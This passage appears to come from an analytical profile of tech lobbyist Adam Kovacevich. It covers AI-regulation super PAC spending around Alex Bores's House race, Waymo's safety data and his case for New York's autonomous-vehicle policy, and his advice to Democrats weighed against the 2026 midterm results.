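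Kovacevich's December remark fit poorly with that campaign, because he credited two Democratic states with setting the standard just as the White House was trying to stop them. But the remark did not commit him to leaving AI regulation to the states. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he expected a Democratic Congress to pass bipartisan AI regulation. In November his group called on the incoming Congress to set safety standards. Neither the prediction nor the call amounts to support for preemption, because Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further. It could also forbid states to go further, and for developers that choice may matter more than the minimum itself.

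### Alex Bores and the AI super PACs

The RAISE Act became an issue in the 2026 congressional elections when Bores ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC, set out to defeat him. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors had launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

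Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival organization, Public First Action, in February 2026. The company explained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations opposing efforts to mobilize people who understood what was at stake in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). A week later, Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). His opponents had already spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking him.

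By the Democratic primary on June 23, groups favoring AI safety rules had spent $19 million for Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation.

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the super PACs were trying to influence politicians as much as to win seats. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First Action wanted them to know that it would support anyone who did. He said Anthropic's side had hoped to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". It failed to do that, but Lasher's promise suggests that Leading the Future's threat had not worked either, at least on him. Kovacevich thought it too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

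Kovacevich saw Leading the Future as a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and said that without that support, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." This probably gives Anthropic too much credit. Wiener and Bores wrote the bills, and Anthropic offered only tentative support for an amended SB 1047. Industry groups, including Kovacevich's own, had been fighting such legislation since early 2024, more than a year before Leading the Future existed. Anthropic presented its $20 million gift as an answer to money its opponents had already raised.

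Kovacevich also said he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters." A survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, supported him on this point, ranking AI 29th in importance among 39 issues. But AI had also risen in importance more than any other issue, and an NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. A politician planning for later elections could reasonably weigh the trend more heavily than the ranking.

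## Self-driving cars and the case to Democrats for supporting technology

Kovacevich promotes self-driving cars, an AI product, and wants legislators to pass new laws for them, because companies often cannot operate the cars without a state's permission. In the disputes over frontier models, by contrast, his group mostly asked legislators to drop or soften rules.

In a July 2021 op-ed in the Los Angeles Daily News, *Congress should stop stalling autonomous vehicle technologies*, Kovacevich urged lawmakers to update automobile regulations so that companies could deploy more self-driving cars. That September, Chamber of Progress criticized Tesla for marketing its cars as "self-driving" when they were not fully autonomous. The complaint was fair, but it also suited Waymo, whose cars do run without a person at the wheel and which, unlike Tesla, was one of the group's first corporate partners.

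### What he wants New York to do

Kovacevich's fullest recent statement on self-driving cars is *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026), an op-ed he published in Streetsblog on July 31. New York had let Waymo's testing permit expire in March. He argued that speeding, distraction and impairment cause most traffic deaths there, and that self-driving technology could eliminate these human errors. He added that the cars would help older people, people with disabilities, night-shift workers and residents of areas with little public transit.

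He accepted a good deal of regulation. He asked New York City to expand a pilot program that uses trained safety drivers, with more vehicles, a longer timeline and public reporting of the results. State legislators would then use the evidence to write a framework for testing, insuring and deploying the cars. He endorsed "clear safety benchmarks" but did not propose any or say what should happen to a company that misses them. He rejected a continued halt and the "patchwork of waivers" that companies now depend on.

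A framework for testing self-driving cars puts duties on developers before release, which Chamber of Progress opposed for AI models in SB 1047. One reason to treat the two differently is that regulators can count crashes, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. The companies' interests also differ, because a framework in New York would open a market to Waymo, while SB 1047 would have added duties for companies already free to release their models.

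His Streetsblog author page identifies him as the leader of a technology industry coalition and a former employee of Google and Lime, but does not mention Waymo's support for the coalition. In August 2026, Streetsblog reported that Uber and Waymo had spent more than $15 million that year lobbying New York politicians.

### The safety record

Kovacevich cited Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same environment. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer serious injury crashes, 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall. Waymo also reported the 82 percent figure in its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune covered that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

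Waymo's analysis of its own product needs outside support. Kovacevich cited the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that autonomous vehicles had 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes reported to the police. He said the institute had "no stake in the outcome", which is a little too strong because auto insurers fund it. But the institute is independent of Waymo, and its estimate for injury crashes nearly matches Waymo's.

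Kovacevich handled the opposing evidence less well. When critics cited a Hunter College analysis, he answered that even its lead author admitted the limits of the evidence. The lead author had compared Waymo to a rookie who gets two hits in five tries "and claims to be a .400 hitter", but he was criticizing Waymo for claiming too much from a small sample. That criticism does not discredit the Hunter study, and if it is right, it weakens the figures Kovacevich had just given.

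Waymo's 270 million miles are now a large enough sample to judge injuries, but still a small one for deaths. Americans suffer a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles of driving, so human drivers would have had only three or four over that distance. The evidence that robotaxis prevent injuries is strong, and fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but nobody has yet measured the number of lives saved with much precision. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars, though Kovacevich wrote of "autonomous vehicles" in general.

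Safety researchers had doubted that the industry would progress this quickly. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) warned Congress that the technology would easily need five more years to mature, and perhaps 25. Waymo's results on city streets have shown that the 25-year forecast was too long. Koopman also warned that companies have significant incentives to cut corners, which is a reason to require the public reporting that Kovacevich supports.

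Crash statistics can miss safety risks, as a problem on California's freeways showed in November 2026. Several Waymo cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so the episode would not add to injury counts. But several cars made the same mistake, which matters for safety because cars running the same software can all fail in the same situation. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

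California's response resembles the "measured rollout" Kovacevich recommends. Regulators removed the cars from one type of road and let them keep running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The state had strengthened its oversight and enforcement in April while opening its roads to heavy driverless trucks, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). New York would need a similar power to withdraw permission quickly, but Kovacevich's op-ed doesn't mention this.

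### Jobs and car dependence

Labor unions fear that self-driving vehicles will take drivers' jobs. The Pacific Research Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, likened California Democrats who wanted to slow the adoption of driverless trucks to the people who condemned the first automobiles. The California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* analyzes a 2025 bill that proposed to ban vehicles without a human operator from delivering commercial goods to homes and businesses.

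Kovacevich wrote that self-driving cars are already creating jobs in manufacturing, maintenance and fleet operations, most of which pay above the national median wage and require no college degree. He did not estimate how many driving jobs would disappear. A robotaxi company saves money largely by not paying drivers, so it is unlikely to create as many jobs as it replaces. Fewer injuries may still justify the job losses, but he should have included those losses in his argument.

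In their introduction to the op-ed, Streetsblog's editors said they oppose dependence on cars and doubt that self-driving cars will reduce it. Even a perfectly safe robotaxi takes up road space and may draw passengers away from buses and trains. Kovacevich's examples of people whom transit serves badly partly answer this objection, since a night-shift worker may have no bus to take. But the examples do not show how traffic in a dense city would change if robotaxis became cheap and common.

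### His advice to Democrats

Kovacevich believes Democrats often regulate technology in ways their own voters dislike. He drew that lesson from California's vote for Proposition 22 and has since applied it widely. He argued in Fortune that the FTC was "chasing Facebook's ghost" in its cases against Meta, then one of his group's funders. In April 2024, he argued there that new wage laws for gig workers were "backfiring big-time".

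After Kamala Harris lost the 2024 presidential election, Kovacevich extended the argument to the party's whole economic message. Chamber of Progress' *New Election Exit Polling* (2024) presents a survey that Morning Consult conducted right after the vote, in which 65 percent of voters named high costs as the biggest problem facing the economy and 15 percent named corporate power. Voters also ranked regulating technology companies last among 12 election priorities. Kovacevich said Democrats had wasted time on "corporate bogeymen" and needed to "shelve their campaign against companies".

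The survey supports the first half of his advice better than the second. It shows that voters cared most about prices, but voters can still support a policy they consider a low priority, and those who worry about prices may blame companies. "Price-raising consolidation" was one of voters' top three concerns about technology policy, along with scams and misinformation. Preventing mergers that raise prices is a central purpose of antitrust law.

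Harris's defeat also complicates his argument. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), he posted constantly during the campaign about how much friendlier to business she was than Joe Biden. If so, the party lost with a candidate he considered an improvement on Biden. He could answer that voters were judging Biden's record rather than hers, but then her defeat is weak evidence about whether a friendlier message wins votes.

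In 2025 Kovacevich concentrated on repairing the Democratic Party's relations with the technology industry. That August, The Wall Street Journal described him as a would-be "marriage counselor" who had spent months asking Democrats, technology workers and former Biden officials what had driven executives away. "It would be an own goal for us to become the anti-innovation party," he told the newspaper. The Nerd Reich's *Democrats Urged to Bow Down to Tech Fascism* reprints the passage to attack it. He also discussed the populist turn against technology on a podcast, TechFreedom's *Do Tech Optimists Have a Party?*. Its listed topics included a mocking warning to beware "the groups", as moderate Democrats often call the progressive organizations they accuse of pulling the party left.

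Dave Vorland of Chamber of Progress, Kovacevich's organization, made a similar case in *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (CalMatters, September 2026). Vorland is a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations and leads the organization's Blue Horizon Project. He argued that after 2016 Democrats fell into a "techlash trap", blaming technology companies for the party's own political failures. He called the result a political disaster and recommended "pro-innovation progressivism" with guardrails where necessary. As evidence that partnership works, he pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave semiconductor companies grants and tax breaks. That is a weak test of how to treat an industry, because companies rarely object to subsidies, and the harder cases are rules that would cost them money.

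### Whether Democrats lost Silicon Valley

Some prominent Democrats share Vorland's view. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a major donor, said the party "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley's most prominent Democrats*).

The phrase "a section" is more accurate than Vorland's headline. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against Trump in 2024. About 80 percent of political donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in that election cycle, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). Democrats' losses were concentrated among well-known executives and investors, who have few votes but can pay for super PACs.

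It is also unclear how much the party's tone contributed to the executives' departure. The Nerd Reich complained that the Journal's story blamed Democrats entirely and ignored what the executives were willing to overlook in Trump. Just after the election, Kovacevich himself argued in *Public praise and shared foes*, a POLITICO podcast episode, that executives' praise for Trump might be strategic, given the president-elect's "personal grievance agenda". If they were flattering Trump because he could hurt them, a warmer Democratic message would not have brought them back while he held power.

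### Where he breaks with Trump

In February 2026, Kovacevich criticized the Trump administration's threats against Anthropic, which was refusing to lift limits on how the military could use its models. In June, his group filed a court brief supporting the company.

This shows that he can urge Democrats to get along with the industry without supporting whatever Trump does for or to it. Defending Anthropic also took some independence, because by October the group's backers included OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But it is limited evidence of his independence, since Google, another backer, is an investor in Anthropic, and every technology company has reason to fear a government that punishes a supplier for refusing its terms.

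### The charge that the strategy serves the industry

On November 22, 2024, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accused Kovacevich of "turning Silicon Valley's policy preferences into the Democratic platform" by presenting an industry agenda as the party's only pragmatic choice. It cited his career, his donation to Jim Jordan, and his post-election attacks on Biden's staff and on the left's opposition to cryptocurrency. It also could not verify a quotation in his biography that called him "a significant voice in the progressive movement".

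His interests are a good reason to check his claims, but they do not make the claims false. The watchdog disagreed with him about why Harris lost the election, and offered little evidence for its view that courting business had not helped her. Before the vote, Kovacevich had blamed the organization for Biden's unpopularity because it had "torpedoed Biden nominees with business experience". This explanation is hard to believe because few voters follow such nominations, and voters in his own group's survey cared mainly about the cost of living.

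Kovacevich's broader reply to such charges has been that a Democrat can want more equality without being hostile to business, as he argued in the 2021 dispute over the word "progressive". Chamber of Progress gives its corporate partners no vote, but that doesn't address the suspicion that it would attract few partners if it gave Democrats different advice.

In October 2026, Sludge reported that Helen Milby, who sits on Chamber of Progress's advisory board, is also treasurer and top paid fundraising adviser to the New Democrat Coalition's political action committee (Shaw, 2026, *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech*). The committee paid Milby's firm $462,000 from January 2025 through August 2026. Milby also runs GlobalWIN, a nonprofit with corporate partners. In September, GlobalWIN took congressional staff to the Bay Area to meet companies including Waymo and Anthropic. Chamber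 of Progress says it wants to "shape the kind of Democrats who win in 2026".

The coalition's 2025 innovation agenda is close to Kovacevich's position. It rejects licensing for AI developers and calls instead for transparency standards, voluntary cooperation, and punishment for harmful uses of AI such as fraud. Shaw showed that the technology industry has several ways to reach the people who hold these views, but not that Milby or Chamber of Progress wrote the agenda. Moderate Democrats had also supported the industry for decades before the group existed. But the committee had endorsed 50 candidates, including 36 of the 46 in the party's program to win Republican districts, so the connection could matter more as the coalition grows.

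### The 2026 midterms

Most Democrats moved away from Kovacevich's advice well before the midterms. In November 2025, the party's candidates won "wherever they campaigned on AI limits", according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Several had pressed companies to pay more for the electricity their data centers use. A month later, The Bulwark's *Dems to America* described party leaders who saw a political opportunity in opposing the industry. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut predicted that AI would be the biggest issue in politics over the next decade.

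In 2024, Kovacevich presented lowering costs and attacking companies as alternatives. The campaign over data centers weakened that contrast, because a candidate who says data centers raise electricity bills can campaign on costs while attacking companies. Whether the claim holds depends on who pays for new power plants and lines in each area, but the message fits his finding that voters care most about prices.

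Polls on AI also gave candidates reason to think the issue was safe. Pew found in April 2025 that 58 percent of Americans worried that AI regulation would not go far enough, while 21 percent worried it would go too far, according to The Nation (2025). The New Republic later reported on a survey of 2,511 working-class voters, commissioned by a progressive organizing group, which found that they were suspicious of data centers and supported temporary limits on new ones.

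Both sides have used polls that favor their case. The advocacy group Demand Progress tested two messages on 1,200 registered voters in May 2025, and its populist argument about corporate power did better than an "abundance" argument about removing obstacles to growth. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research, found that 79 percent of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected that the poll's real purpose was to learn which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". This is a good reason to distrust the poll as a neutral measure of opinion. But Kovacevich and his critics disagree about which message helps Democrats, so the poll is relevant to their argument if its wording was fair.

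By October, Michael Scherer of The Atlantic was writing that Democratic "revulsion toward Big Tech" had defined the midterms (quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech*, 2026). The party then made historic gains in Congress, state legislatures and governorships. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collected victory speeches about technology. Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily to defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio and told supporters, "I do not work for data centers." Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois boasted of "the toughest AI regulations in the country".

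These results are strong evidence against Vorland's claim that hostility to technology companies is a political disaster, but much weaker evidence that such hostility wins elections. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Hendrix chose speeches that mentioned technology. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found in July that 28 percent of voters named threats to democracy as their top issue and 27 percent named the economy. This is consistent with Kovacevich's view that AI was not a top priority for voters, although candidates clearly thought it worth mentioning.

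Some winners expressed more mixed views. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said AI could create "whole new industries" but warned against letting "a few of these tech bros" make the rules. Governor Hochul, whom Kovacevich had praised in December for signing the RAISE Act, told supporters that New York was holding the largest AI companies accountable. She also took credit for the country's first moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.
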